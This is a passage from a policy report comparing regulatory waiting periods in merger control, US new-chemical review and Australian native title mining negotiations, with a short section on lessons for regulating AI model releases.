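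During the 30 days, the agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or send both companies a "second request" for internal documents and data. A second request keeps the deal on hold until both companies have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. Collecting the documents can take months, and the companies partly control the length of the wait by how quickly they do it. The FTC notes that the two sides can agree to extend the final 30 days to resolve remaining issues without litigation. Companies sign these timing agreements because an agency that has run out of time may well sue.

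When the waiting period ends, the agency can drop the case, sign a settlement or ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. Unless a court stops the deal, the companies may close it, but that doesn't mean the government has approved it. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and let both go ahead, then sued over them in 2020 and lost in November 2025.

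Early termination spares harmless deals most of the waiting period, but how often the agencies grant it depends on the policy at the time. They granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests in fiscal year 2019 and only three of 858 in 2024, after the Biden administration had halted the practice. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911.

### The European procedure

Article 7 of the Merger Regulation (European Union, 2004) forbids companies to carry out a merger above certain size thresholds until the European Commission has cleared it. The first phase of review lasts 25 working days from a complete notification, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case.

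If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days. This becomes 105 if the companies offer remedies on or after the 55th day, which gives officials three more weeks to examine the offer. The Commission and the companies can also agree to extend the phase by up to 20 working days. Both phases together can therefore last 160 working days, or about seven and a half months. The Commission can also suspend the deadline when a company's conduct forces it to demand information by formal decision.

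If the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as cleared. A deal in the United States can also proceed if officials don't act in time, but the two systems differ when officials object. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* explains that the Commission can prohibit a merger without asking a court. The companies then have to appeal while the deal stays forbidden, and few deals can wait for the outcome.

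In the United States, the agency has to persuade a judge to block a merger. The FTC sued in August 2025 to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies with ongoing clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. The FTC won an injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. Earlier that year, it had sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices. It lost, but the lawsuit prompted GTCR to sell part of a competing coatings business.

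| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First wait | 30 days | 25 working days, or 35 with remedies |
| Longer review | Until 30 days after both companies comply with the second request | 90 working days, up to 125 with extensions |
| Who can stop the deal | A court, at the agency's request | The Commission, subject to appeal |
| If officials do nothing | The companies may close, but the agency can still sue later | The law treats the deal as cleared |
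| Maximum penalty for closing early | $53,088 a day (2025) | 10% of annual turnover |

### UnitedHealth and Amedisys

One recent American case went through nearly every step. In June 2023 UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, agreed to buy Amedisys, a home nursing and hospice provider, for $3.3 billion. UnitedHealth already owned one of Amedisys's main competitors. The companies filed their notifications, and in August the Justice Department sent a second request, so they could not close the deal while they gathered documents.

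In June 2024 they agreed to sell some of their locations to a smaller operator, VitalCaring. The department thought this was not enough, and in November it sued to block the merger, together with the attorneys general of Maryland, Illinois, New Jersey and New York. It argued that the reduced competition would hurt patients, insurers and nurses.

The two sides settled in August 2025, before trial. UnitedHealth and Amedisys agreed to divest at least 164 locations in 19 states, which the FTC calls the largest divestiture of outpatient healthcare services ever to resolve a merger challenge. The companies completed the merger that month, almost 26 months after announcing it, and a judge approved the settlement in December.

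The settlement also included a $1.1 million penalty for Amedisys, which the department had accused of falsely certifying that its answers to the document requests were complete. Such certificates matter under the American rules because compliance with the second request starts the final 30 days of the waiting period.

### How often the authorities intervene

| | United States, fiscal year 2025 | European Union, 2025 |
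|---|---|---|
| Mergers notified | 2,006 | 384 |
| Longer reviews opened | 41 | 4 |
| Formal settlements or conditional clearances | 5 | 9 |
| Deals restructured after officials objected | 4 | No comparable count |
| Lawsuits or prohibitions | 5 lawsuits | No prohibitions |
| Deals abandoned because of officials' concerns | 4 | None in major cases |

The European figures come from the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), except those for abandoned deals, which come from the law firm Dechert's survey of merger timing, *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). Two of the 18 American interventions concerned deals that the companies did not have to notify. American agencies issued second requests for about 2% of the filings that could have led to one. The Commission used a simplified procedure for 88% of its decisions.

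Settlements are far more common than prohibitions over the long run too. Between September 1990 and May 2025, the European Commission received 9,647 notifications, cleared 512 mergers on conditions and prohibited 33. Companies withdrew another 257, in some cases probably because they expected to lose. Companies must also have made many of the concessions in the conditional clearances because the Commission had the power to prohibit their mergers.

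Contested mergers take much longer than the statutory periods suggest. According to Dechert, European cases that ended with remedies in the first phase took an average of 11.9 months from announcement to clearance in 2025, although the law allows 35 working days for that phase. The companies spent about ten of those months talking to officials before they notified the deal. They could have notified sooner, but the Commission can declare a notification incomplete, and a company that notifies before officials understand the case risks a second phase.

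Major American investigations averaged 12.3 months, the longest average in the survey's 15 years. The slowest, into the French company Safran's purchase of an aircraft-controls business from RTX, took over 23 months. Safran had to sell its own North American business making actuators, the devices that move an aircraft's tail surfaces. More recently, Akin (2026) found that American reviews were getting shorter.

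### Whether negotiated remedies work

The FTC (2017) examined the outcomes of the 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012. Staff did detailed case studies of 50 orders to determine whether competition in each market had stayed at its old level or returned to it. For another 15, covering businesses such as supermarkets and funeral homes, they relied on questionnaires sent to the buyers of the divested assets. They assessed the remaining 24, all in pharmaceuticals, using internal and public information.

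Every divestiture of an ongoing business in the case studies succeeded, as did most sales of selected assets, such as a few factories or product lines. The FTC presented the results as a success, but Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* pointed out that about one order in five had failed. According to Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer, 78% of orders were likely to succeed quickly when buyers had no complaints about how the sale was run, compared with 56% when they did.

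Two failures fell outside the study period. A 2013 order allowed the car rental company Hertz to buy Dollar Thrifty, and a 2015 order allowed the supermarket chain Albertsons to buy Safeway. In both cases, buyers of the divested assets went bankrupt within a year. In the Albertsons case, Haggen, a regional grocer with 18 stores, had taken on 146 more. Albertsons then bought some of them back.

In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, collected published studies of what happened to prices after individual mergers. Prices typically rose, even where the government had negotiated remedies, and they rose most where the remedy was a promise about conduct, such as a commitment to keep supplying competitors. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that his sample was too small and too mixed to support general claims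 about the agencies' policy.

Both bodies of evidence have an obvious weakness. The FTC was evaluating its own work, relying partly on what firms that had bought the assets said, while Kwoka depended on whichever mergers other economists had chosen to study. Still, selling a complete business plausibly works better than a promise about conduct, because officials don't have to supervise the seller for years. The Commission seems to agree, since every remedy it accepted in 2025 was a divestiture. It has also become less willing to trust companies to find a buyer later. In 55% of the 2025 cases with divestitures, the companies needed an approved buyer before they could close the merger, according to Dechert.

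### Penalties for closing early

Companies can break the waiting rule without formally closing if they let the buyer run the target's business too soon, which lawyers call gun jumping. According to the FTC, the oil producer EP Energy let its buyer, Verdun, and a related company, XCL, take over significant parts of its daily operations during the wait. The three companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty over the $1.4 billion deal. American penalties are capped per day, so they are modest for large firms. A company that ignored an entire 30-day wait would owe at most about $1.6 million.

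Europe's penalties are much heavier. In 2018 the Commission fined Altice, a telecoms group, €124.5 million for acting on its purchase of PT Portugal before the merger was cleared. The contract had given Altice a veto over some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and Altice had intervened in the company's commercial affairs. The European courts later reduced the fine to about €115 million. The Commission had approved the merger itself, on conditions.

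Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, took a bigger risk in August 2021 by completing its purchase of Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer, while the Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in July 2023. But Grail's sales were too small for the deal to meet the notification thresholds of the EU or any member state, and the Commission had taken the case on referral from national authorities. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from authorities that had no power to review the deal themselves, as Chambers reports. The Commission then withdrew the fine. Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024, after losing much of a parallel dispute with the FTC.

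### Urgent cases

Because a failing company may not survive the wait, Article 7(3) of the European regulation lets the Commission lift the ban on closing at a company's request. The Commission must weigh the harm that waiting would do to the companies and others against the merger's threat to competition. It can attach conditions and can decide before the companies have notified it of the merger.

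The Spanish bank Banco Popular ran out of cash in June 2017, and European authorities sold it to Santander overnight for one euro. The European Commission let Santander take control at once, reviewed the merger afterwards and cleared it in August. Such permissions are rare. The Commission granted 140 from 1990 to May 2025, or about one for every 70 notifications.

### What carries over to AI releases

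The European treatment of late offers would suit AI well. A developer that proposed a new filter on day 50 of a 60-day standstill would leave officials little time to test it for weaknesses, so a statute could add two or three weeks whenever a developer offers safeguards late. Just as merger authorities can insist on an approved buyer before closing, an AI regulator could require that a promised safeguard be working and tested before launch. X, for example, began training Grok before finishing its planned safeguards.

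Merger control also shows that several authorities can agree on one remedy. When the software company Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion in 2025, the sale of some design-software products to Keysight satisfied regulators in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. A developer launching a model worldwide would want AI regulators to agree on one remedy too, but the regulators would first need broadly similar rules and some way to share confidential test results.

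The Illumina ruling concerned a deal that officials thought was dangerous but that fell outside the law because the company involved had too little revenue. An AI statute with triggers based on revenue or computing power could miss a dangerous model in the same way. Since the ruling, several European countries have adopted powers to call in mergers below their thresholds, and Dechert counts 12 that now have them. A similar power for AI would let a regulator impose a standstill on a model that the statute's triggers had missed, but it would create some uncertainty for smaller developers.

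A regulator also needs clear authority over the contents of the notice. The FTC introduced a more demanding merger form in February 2025, arguing that the nearly 50-year-old form it replaced was inadequate. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and companies could go back to the old one while the FTC appealed. A statute that listed AI tests in detail would soon be out of date, because those tests change much faster than merger forms. Leaving the list to officials would invite the same kind of lawsuit.

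Negotiated conditions are harder to transfer to AI. A divestiture is a single sale, and the new owner then has its own reasons to compete. The conditions a regulator might ask of an AI developer, such as filters, limits on access or monitoring for misuse, are promises about conduct, the type of remedy that did worst in Kwoka's data. They would need supervision for as long as the model was in use. The comparison is imperfect, because a merged company profits directly from raising prices, while an AI developer usually gains nothing when criminals misuse its model. But safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so the developer would have some reason to weaken them once officials stopped checking.

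Regulators can sometimes undo a completed merger. The Commission can order companies to dissolve one they completed illegally, and Illumina divested Grail almost three years after buying it. Undoing a merger is difficult once the firms have combined their staff and systems, which the FTC (2023) gives as a reason for making companies wait. A regulator could likewise order a developer to switch off a hosted model released too early. But if the developer had published the weights, the regulator could only fine it, and a fine at the level set by American merger law would be trivial for a large AI company.

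## The 90-day notice for new chemicals in the United States

In chemicals law, unlike merger control, Congress reversed the default outcome but kept the waiting period, so the two defaults can be compared. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. Until June 2016, the company could start when the 90 days ended unless the agency had acted to stop it. Since then, it has had to wait for the agency's decision, however late. The EPA now imposes conditions on a much larger share of new chemicals, and it rarely finishes a review within 90 days.

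### From notice to decision

A chemical is new if it isn't on the EPA's inventory, which listed 86,631 substances in February 2022. The company's premanufacture notice describes the chemical, its uses, the planned volume and whatever the company knows about the risks. Section 5 of the act doesn't require a standard set of safety tests, so the agency's scientists often have to estimate toxicity from similar molecules.

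The EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. According to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit, the EPA had used this power only once since 2016, because of a government shutdown.

The review ends in one of five findings. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start. The agency must impose restrictions if it finds that the chemical presents or may present such a risk, that it has too little information to judge, or that production and exposure will be substantial. It is not allowed to consider the cost to industry when it judges the risk.

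### Consent orders

The EPA imposes most restrictions through a consent order, which it drafts and the company signs after the two discuss the terms. An order might cap production, require respirators for workers, forbid releases into rivers, or make the company pay for a toxicity test before output passes a certain volume. On 1 April 2025, 81 of the 427 notices under review were waiting for the company's signature, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

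An order binds only the company that signs it. To bind competitors, the EPA has to issue a "significant new use rule", which requires any company to give 90 days' notice before using the chemical in a way the rule doesn't allow. The agency is slow to do this. In November 2025, 148 chemicals were still waiting for a proposed rule, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies.

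An order's effect depends heavily on its wording. In the best-known order, from 2009, DuPont agreed to capture or destroy 99% of the emissions from making GenX, a chemical used in non-stick coatings. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, downstream of the factory, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. Chemours, which had taken over the plant, said the GenX was a by-product of a different process, which the order didn't cover.

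### The change of default in 2016

The Lautenberg Act of 22 June 2016 changed both the default outcome and the way the EPA imposes restrictions.

| | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 days end without a decision | The company may start | The company must keep waiting |
| Cost to the EPA of being late | It can no longer use section 5 to restrict the chemical | It refunds the fee |
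| The company rejects an order | The EPA must ask a court for an injunction | The order takes effect, and the company may sue |

The old wording of section 5, reproduced in the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, let a company block a proposed order by filing objections within 30 days, after which the EPA had to go to court. In this respect section 5 used to resemble American merger control and now works more like European merger control, where the company has to go to court.

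Under the current rules, the EPA refunds the whole fee if it misses the deadline, unless the company unduly delayed the process. The EPA set the fee at $37,000 in 2024 for all but small businesses, which is trivial next to the value of a product that a factory is waiting to make. The refund doesn't end the agency's duty to finish the review. (Gottheimer's AI bill, which would let a developer release its model if the review ran late, has the pre-2016 default.)

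### Outcomes before and after

The early figures below are calculated from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and the later ones from the agency's current statistics.

| | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices counted | 40,151 received | 2,267 completed |
| Orders with conditions, testing or a ban | 4% | 45% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 5% | 21% |
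| Neither | 91% | 34% |

The rise is real, but the table overstates it a little. The early count includes only withdrawals "in face of action", while the later one includes all withdrawals, and some companies must have withdrawn because they lost interest. The EPA had also become more active before the change than the long-term average suggests. In the fiscal years 2013 to 2015, orders and withdrawals came to about 14% of notices. Including new use rules issued without an order brings that to roughly 35%, although some of these rules concerned older notices.

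Outright refusals remain very rare. Of the 2,267 completed notices, 23 ended in a ban or a requirement to finish tests before starting, and a federal appeals court annulled nine of those orders in March 2024. The EPA mostly uses its power to refuse as leverage to get companies to accept conditions.

Results have also varied widely under the same statute. The EPA cleared 16% of completed notices without restrictions in fiscal year 2017, 66% in 2019 and 14% in 2023. Part of this variation probably comes from labeling, because the agency counts a chemical as unrestricted even when it issues a new use rule alongside the clearance. Bergeson & Campbell found that 84% of decisions in fiscal year 2025 imposed some kind of regulation. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted only 13 "not likely" findings so far in 2026.

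### Late reviews and stopped clocks

GAO measured how long the EPA took from receiving a premanufacture notice to completing its review. In 2019, the best full year, it finished 14% of reviews within 90 days. In 2021 it finished 6% in that time, while 71% took more than 180 days. One in ten notices from 2018 was still under review in May 2022.

The backlog has since grown. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counted 204 notices under review in January 2021 and 361 in June 2023. In April 2025 the EPA had 427, including notices for microorganisms and new uses, or about two years' work at its fiscal year 2024 pace. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, 416 of them past the 90-day mark and 307 waiting more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's total for 1 June was 571, down slightly from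 584 in January. It is higher than the council's, probably because it includes exemption applications.

Yet EPA officials told GAO that they had missed almost no deadlines, because the company had agreed to suspend the review period in almost every case. They found 22 exceptions in six years, which they blamed on data entry errors. Twenty of those were late by a week or less.

Suppose that on day 80 the EPA still doesn't know whether a chemical harms fish. If the company insists on a decision by day 90, it will probably get an order that forbids releases into water, or one that forbids production until someone has done the test. If it pauses the review period for 60 days, it can send a study or show that its process releases nothing. Holding the EPA to the deadline would gain the company a refund at best, so almost all companies agree to wait. No refund is due during the pause, because the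 review period hasn't ended.

Companies also did this under the old law, because a proposed order could still lead to a court fight. In August 2010 the EPA recommended a consent order for a chemical listed as P-10-0494 in its *Premanufacture Notices (PMNs) and Significant New Use Notices (SNUNs) Table*. The company withdrew its notice in May 2017. A default that favours the company evidently doesn't guarantee a quick result if the company would rather negotiate than risk a refusal.

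### Exemptions for small volumes and market tests

More than half of each year's applications ask for an exemption from the full review. The low-volume exemption covers chemicals a company makes in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year, which is enough for many products used in chipmaking or batteries. The EPA has 30 days to review an application and may grant it on condition that the company limits how it processes, uses or disposes of the chemical. An exemption covers only the applicant, so any other manufacturer must file its own notice.

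From June 2016 to April 2025 the EPA granted 79% of the exemption applications it completed. Until recently a company seeking a small-volume exemption could treat silence after 30 days as approval. A December 2024 rule requires the company to wait for a decision, as Congress chose for full notices. The rule also excludes PFAS, the very persistent "forever chemicals", from the exemption. Beveridge & Diamond report that exemption reviews were also running past 30 days in 2026.

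A company can also apply for a test-marketing exemption, which lets it supply a few customers for a limited time to see whether the product sells. This resembles a staged release. The agency has 45 days to decide on an application. Companies have submitted only 18 since June 2016.

### Lost products and missing evidence of safety

Industry groups told GAO that delays discourage research and keep older, more dangerous chemicals in use, because new chemicals are usually safer than those they replace. The EPA's head of chemical safety partly agreed in 2022, telling Congress that the delays had held back new chemicals, some of them designed to replace riskier ones. Nobody seems to have counted how often delays keep a riskier chemical in use.

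The claim about innovation has better support. Companies must tell the EPA when they begin producing a new chemical, and these reports fell from an average of 355 a year in fiscal years 2013 to 2015 to 109 a year in 2022 to 2024. But even under the old law, companies filed some 40,000 notices and reported starting production of only about 14,200 chemicals, so many of the notices that now stall would never have led to a product. Manufacturing Dive also reports a survey in which 70% of the trade association's responding members said they had chosen to launch products abroad because of problems with EPA reviews, but this is weak evidence because the association is lobbying to change the law.

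Health and environmental groups think the old system was fast because it was superficial. Before 2016 the EPA dropped about 80% of submissions from further review without a formal finding, and those chemicals could go on sale. A health group told GAO that reviews would go faster if companies sent complete information at the start, and that speed is the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure a thorough check. EPA figures support the point about incomplete information. Between October 2024 and March 2025 its staff completed 178 initial risk assessments and 80 revisions of earlier ones, often because a company had sent new data.

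The Environmental Defense Fund (2017) was too optimistic when it called the first backlog temporary, although the number of waiting cases had halved in a few months.

In early 2026, Republicans in both houses published draft bills to speed up the reviews. The Senate draft would narrow which uses of a chemical the EPA considers and exempt more low-volume chemicals, according to The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*. At a hearing in March, Michal Freedhoff, who ran the programme under President Biden, supported some of the changes but opposed letting chemicals onto the market without a formal review. Congress had apparently passed neither bill by mid-November, when Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) advertised a talk on the prospects for legislation.

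### Other causes of the delay

Congress changed several rules at once in 2016, so the new default may not explain everything that has happened since. Congress also told the EPA to ignore costs, to consider vulnerable groups such as workers, and to issue orders that had previously been optional. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that Richard Engler of Bergeson & Campbell, testifying for an industry coalition, blamed vague wording in the act for leading the agency to find a possible risk in almost every chemical. A law could keep the same default and use a narrower test.

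The EPA's own explanation is a shortage of staff. It says that having to decide every case, instead of about 20% of them, increased its workload fivefold while its funding stayed roughly level for six years. But companies now file far fewer notices, down from roughly 630 in fiscal year 2015 to 192 in 2024. A fifth of the 2015 notices would be about 125 formal decisions, so the number of decisions has risen by about half, although each probably takes more work than the quick screening that most notices used to get. Still, the new chemicals division was severely short of specialists, with two human health assessors in June 2022. Freedhoff said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left within a year.

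Higher fees may also have reduced the number of notices. The EPA raised the charge for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, at the start of fiscal year 2019, and premanufacture notices fell from 371 in fiscal year 2018 to 178 in 2019. Some companies may have filed early to avoid the increase. Applications for low-volume exemptions also fell after 2016, even though the EPA's silence still counted as approval for them at the time.

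New microorganisms come under the same section and the same default of prohibition as ordinary chemicals, but the EPA finished between 73% and 97% of their reviews within 90 days in each year from 2017 to 2021. It had only 13 to 40 of them a year and cleared nearly all without restrictions, so there was little to negotiate. Reviews can evidently be punctual under this default when cases are few and seldom disputed. For ordinary chemicals, the default probably made delay worse by removing the agency's main reason to finish on time, but these figures can't separate its effect from those of the stricter test, the staff shortage and the fees.

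The benefits are even harder to measure. When an order keeps a chemical out of a river, there is no record of who would otherwise have drunk it, and the EPA counts its decisions but not the illnesses they prevent.

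## The right to negotiate over mining on native title land in Australia

Under Australia's Native Title Act 1993, a state that plans to grant a mining lease on native title land and the mining company must first negotiate with the Aboriginal group that holds or claims the title. The state can't validly grant the lease in the meantime, which makes the procedure a true negotiation window of a kind that neither merger control nor chemicals law provides. It also gives the affected group a part in the talks, whereas the people who drank from the river downstream had none when the Environmental Protection Agency and DuPont agreed on the terms for making GenX. The Aboriginal group has no veto, however. If the talks fail, a tribunal decides whether the project can go ahead, and it has nearly always allowed it.

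Native title means the rights to land that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander groups hold under their own laws and customs. Australia's High Court first recognised these rights in the Mabo case of 1992. They range from exclusive possession to a right to hunt, camp or hold ceremonies on land that other people also use. They generally don't include the minerals, which belong to the state, so a group can't block a mine just by refusing to sell them.

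### From notice to arbitration

The state publishes a notice of the planned lease and sends it to any group with a registered claim or recognised title. The notice sets a "notification day", from which the later periods run. The timetable below assumes a notification day of 1 March.

| Date | Step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Notification day | The lease is on hold |
| 1 June | Last day for a new group to file a claim | A group that files later can't join these talks |
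| 1 July | The claim must be on the official register | If no group is registered, the state may grant the lease without negotiating |
| 1 September | The six-month minimum ends | The talks may continue, or any party may ask for arbitration |
| Two months after the ruling | Last day for a minister to overrule it | The ruling stands, subject to appeal |

Registration of a native title claim determines who has the right to negotiate. When the mining company Adani wanted a coal lease in Queensland, the Wangan and Jagalingou people had this right because their registered claim covered part of the area four months after the notification day, as Mondaq's *Have faith guidance on common issues in native title negotiations* explains. A group doesn't need to have won its case in court, which can take many years. The Yindjibarndi people of Western Australia filed their claim in July 2003, and the Federal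 Court of Australia recognised their title in November 2017.

The state, the company and the native title group must negotiate with a view to obtaining the group's agreement, with or without conditions. The Act, as quoted by the Federal Court of Australia, allows them to discuss payments tied to the project's profits, income or output. They can also ask the National Native Title Tribunal, an independent federal body, to mediate. The Western Australian Government's *Approval flowchart right to negotiate process for mining lease applications* (2025) shows mediation as an optional step on referral.

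Negotiations can last much longer than the six-month minimum. Talks over an exploration permit on land claimed by the Nyikina and Mangala people ran from early 2008 to May 2012, and the Tribunal mediated in the final year, according to Mondaq's *Mining Updates*. The company then asked for arbitration.

In an arbitration, the Tribunal can allow the lease, allow it with conditions, or refuse it. It must consider the effects on the group's rights, culture and important sites, the group's wishes, the project's economic significance and the public interest. Section 38 of the Act forbids the Tribunal to order payments based on profits, income or output, so a group can get a royalty only by agreement. Under section 42, the responsible minister can overrule the Tribunal in the interest of the nation or of a state or territory.

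### The expedited procedure

States grant many exploration licences without these negotiations. A state can say in its notice that it considers a licence suitable for the "expedited procedure". A licence qualifies under section 237 if the activity is unlikely to interfere directly with the group's community life, interfere with especially significant sites, or cause major disturbance to the land. If nobody objects within four months, the state may grant the licence.

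If the group objects, the Tribunal decides whether the licence meets the test. A licence that fails goes back to ordinary negotiation. Companies often settle an objection by signing a heritage agreement, under which they survey the ground with traditional owners before drilling. An objection can give the group some bargaining power, but only if somebody reads every notice and objects in time.

The Yanunijarra Aboriginal Corporation has tried to challenge the state's statement itself, arguing that including it is a decision a court can review, according to the National Native Title Tribunal's *Yanunijarra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia* (2026). The Full Federal Court dismissed its appeal in February 2026. Australia's highest court then heard the case on 10 November, according to the High Court of Australia's *Yanunijarra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC & Ors v. State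 of Western Australia* (2026).

### What good faith requires

The Act doesn't define good faith, so the Tribunal and the courts have had to work out what the duty means. Burnside (2009), in *Negotiation in Good Faith under the Native Title Act*, called the Act's wording "vague and sparse". In *Western Australia v Taylor* (1996), the Tribunal listed 18 signs of bad faith, including unexplained delays, sending negotiators without authority, failing to make counter-proposals, and changing position just as agreement seems near. A party may still bargain hard and may refuse to discuss matters unrelated to the project's effect on native title.

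The courts have been reluctant to ask how far the talks got. The Tribunal declined to arbitrate for the iron ore company Fortescue because it thought the talks had barely begun. In *FMG Pilbara v Cox* (2009), the Full Federal Court rejected that reason, holding that the Act doesn't require negotiations to reach any particular stage before a company applies for arbitration.

Still, a company must negotiate in good faith, not just wait out the six months. Sunstate Sands, which wanted a mining lease in Queensland, negotiated with the native title holders for over 12 months and attended mediation, according to Holding Redlich (2021), but the Tribunal found that it had not negotiated in good faith.

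Mondaq's *Keep the faith pitfalls to avoid when negotiating with native title parties* explains that after a finding of bad faith, the Tribunal cannot decide whether the lease can go ahead. The company has to resume negotiations, and the lease stays on hold. This penalty works better than a small fine would because it delays a company that is in a hurry. It applies only to bad faith by the company or the government, not by the native title group.

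### The Narrabri gas dispute

Santos, an Australian oil and gas company, wants to extract gas from coal seams near Narrabri in New South Wales. It plans up to 850 wells on four leases covering about 95,000 hectares, though the wells and other infrastructure would occupy no more than about 1,000 hectares. According to the National Native Title Tribunal's *Santos NSW Pty Ltd and Another v Gomeroi People and Another* (2025), about 70% of the lease area lies in the Pilliga, a forested region of great cultural importance to the Gomeroi people. The state's planning commission approved the project in September 2020 with 134 conditions, but Santos still needed the leases.

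The Gomeroi voted 162 to 2, with four abstentions, to reject Santos's offer, SBS reported. In the arbitration, which Santos began in 2021, they called the climate scientist Will Steffen as an expert witness, who said the project would add roughly 110 to 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the atmosphere. The Tribunal's president, John Dowsett, thought it wasn't his job to weigh climate change as part of the public interest, according to The Conversation's *The Gomeroi win puts native title holders in a stronger position*. In December 2022 he allowed the leases with one condition.

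The Gomeroi appealed. In March 2024 the Full Federal Court unanimously rejected their five arguments about good faith. But the Northern Daily Leader's *Narrabri gas project appeal granted on public interest* reported that a majority held that the Tribunal should have considered the project's environmental effects when it assessed the public interest. The court set the decision aside in April and sent the case back. Santos maintained in *Federal Court allows appeal against native title future act decision* that it had always negotiated in good faith.

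A new three-member panel reached the same basic result on 19 May 2025. It called the project's contribution to climate change a serious detriment but gave more weight to a reliable gas supply for eastern Australia. This time the panel set 23 conditions, according to *Public interest key to Santos' success in the National Native Title Tribunal* (2025) by Ashurst, the law firm that acted for Santos. All the gas must stay in Australia, because the panel found the project would otherwise not be in the public interest. Other conditions strengthen the protection of Aboriginal heritage and require a ranger programme to look after the Pilliga.

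The Gomeroi appealed again in June 2025. Five days before the November hearing, the Federal Court of Australia ordered that different judges hear the case, because the presiding judge had disclosed links with two people who worked or had worked for Santos (*Gomeroi People v Santos NSW Pty Ltd*, 2025).

Four years of arbitration and litigation had brought the Gomeroi better conditions, including some that Santos would presumably not have chosen, but better conditions were not what they wanted. They had told the Tribunal that the project should not go ahead without their consent, and the Tribunal had to treat this as one factor among many. The right to negotiate helps a group that would accept a mine on good terms much more than it helps a group that wants no mine.

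### Bargaining when refusal is unlikely

By March 2024, the Tribunal had ruled for the developer 149 times and for native title holders trying to stop a project three times, according to The Conversation, a refusal rate of about 2%. The most recent refusal was in 2011.

These figures cover only disputes that reached a ruling. Most negotiations probably end in agreement, but there is no equally clear count of those agreements. The Tribunal's register contains well over a thousand indigenous land use agreements, which are voluntary contracts that can replace the statutory procedure, though many of them concern parks, roads or farming rather than mines.

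Critics argue that near-certain approval weakens a group's bargaining position even when it does reach an agreement. Suppose a mine is worth A$100 million to a company, and the delay from arbitration would cost it A$8 million. With a 2% risk of refusal, it should be willing to pay just under A$10 million to avoid arbitration. With a 30% risk, it would pay up to about A$36 million. (The amounts are invented, and legal costs and the company's reputation would raise both figures.)

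A rare refusal supports this argument. In 2009 the Tribunal turned down a potash project at Lake Disappointment, a sacred site of the Martu people in Western Australia. The company, Reward Minerals, went back to the Martu and reached an agreement about two years later.

A group that loses in arbitration can still claim compensation. Fortescue began mining at its Solomon Hub in Western Australia without a land use agreement with the Yindjibarndi. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Court awarded them A$150 million for cultural loss but only A$136,757, plus interest, for economic loss, according to Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title* (2026). The Yindjibarndi had claimed more than A$1.8 billion. The judge refused to base the economic award on what a reasonable miner would have paid for their consent.

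Both the Yindjibarndi and the state are appealing. If the courts uphold large awards for cultural loss, going ahead without an agreement will become riskier for whoever has to pay them. But the money comes years after the damage, and the Yindjibarndi had to go to court to get it.

The mining industry replies that the system works. The Minerals Council of Australia's *Australian mining backs practical refinements to native title* credits the existing rules with jobs, growth in Indigenous businesses and more than 30 years of agreements. Negotiated agreements can also include royalties, which the Tribunal can't award, and let a group protect particular sites before work starts. Some groups have preferred an agreement to years of litigation with little chance of stopping the mine.

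The agreements are hard to evaluate because many of their terms are confidential. An agreement also doesn't guarantee that heritage will be protected. In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed rock shelters at Juukan Gorge that people had used for about 46,000 years, even though it had an agreement with the traditional owners. That agreement had limited the owners' freedom to object.

### The 2026 review

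A parliamentary inquiry into the destruction of heritage led the government to ask the Australian Law Reform Commission, its independent adviser on legislation, to review these rules. The government tabled the Commission's *Final Report* (2026) in Parliament on 24 June 2026. The report concludes that the system is unfair and in key respects discriminatory, because it denies native title holders protections that other property owners have.

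The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of the Future Acts Regime* (2026) makes 86 recommendations, 12 of which concern the right to negotiate, according to a summary in the report. The commission wants Parliament to write standards of good faith into the Native Title Act. Each party would have to share relevant information, reply within a reasonable time, consider proposals with an open mind and be willing to compromise where appropriate. A party able to help another take part effectively would have to take reasonable steps to do so, including by providing resources. This help could matter a great deal to a small community negotiating with a large company's lawyers.

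The commission would abolish the expedited procedure and instead base the amount of consultation on a project's expected impact. The Tribunal would assess types of activity in advance, so that low-impact work might need only notice and a chance to comment, while most new mining rights would still require negotiation. The government that wants to grant the licence would no longer decide which activities get a faster process.

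The commission would also ban contract terms that stop traditional owners from raising grievances or using their rights under heritage law, which would address one of the problems at Juukan Gorge.

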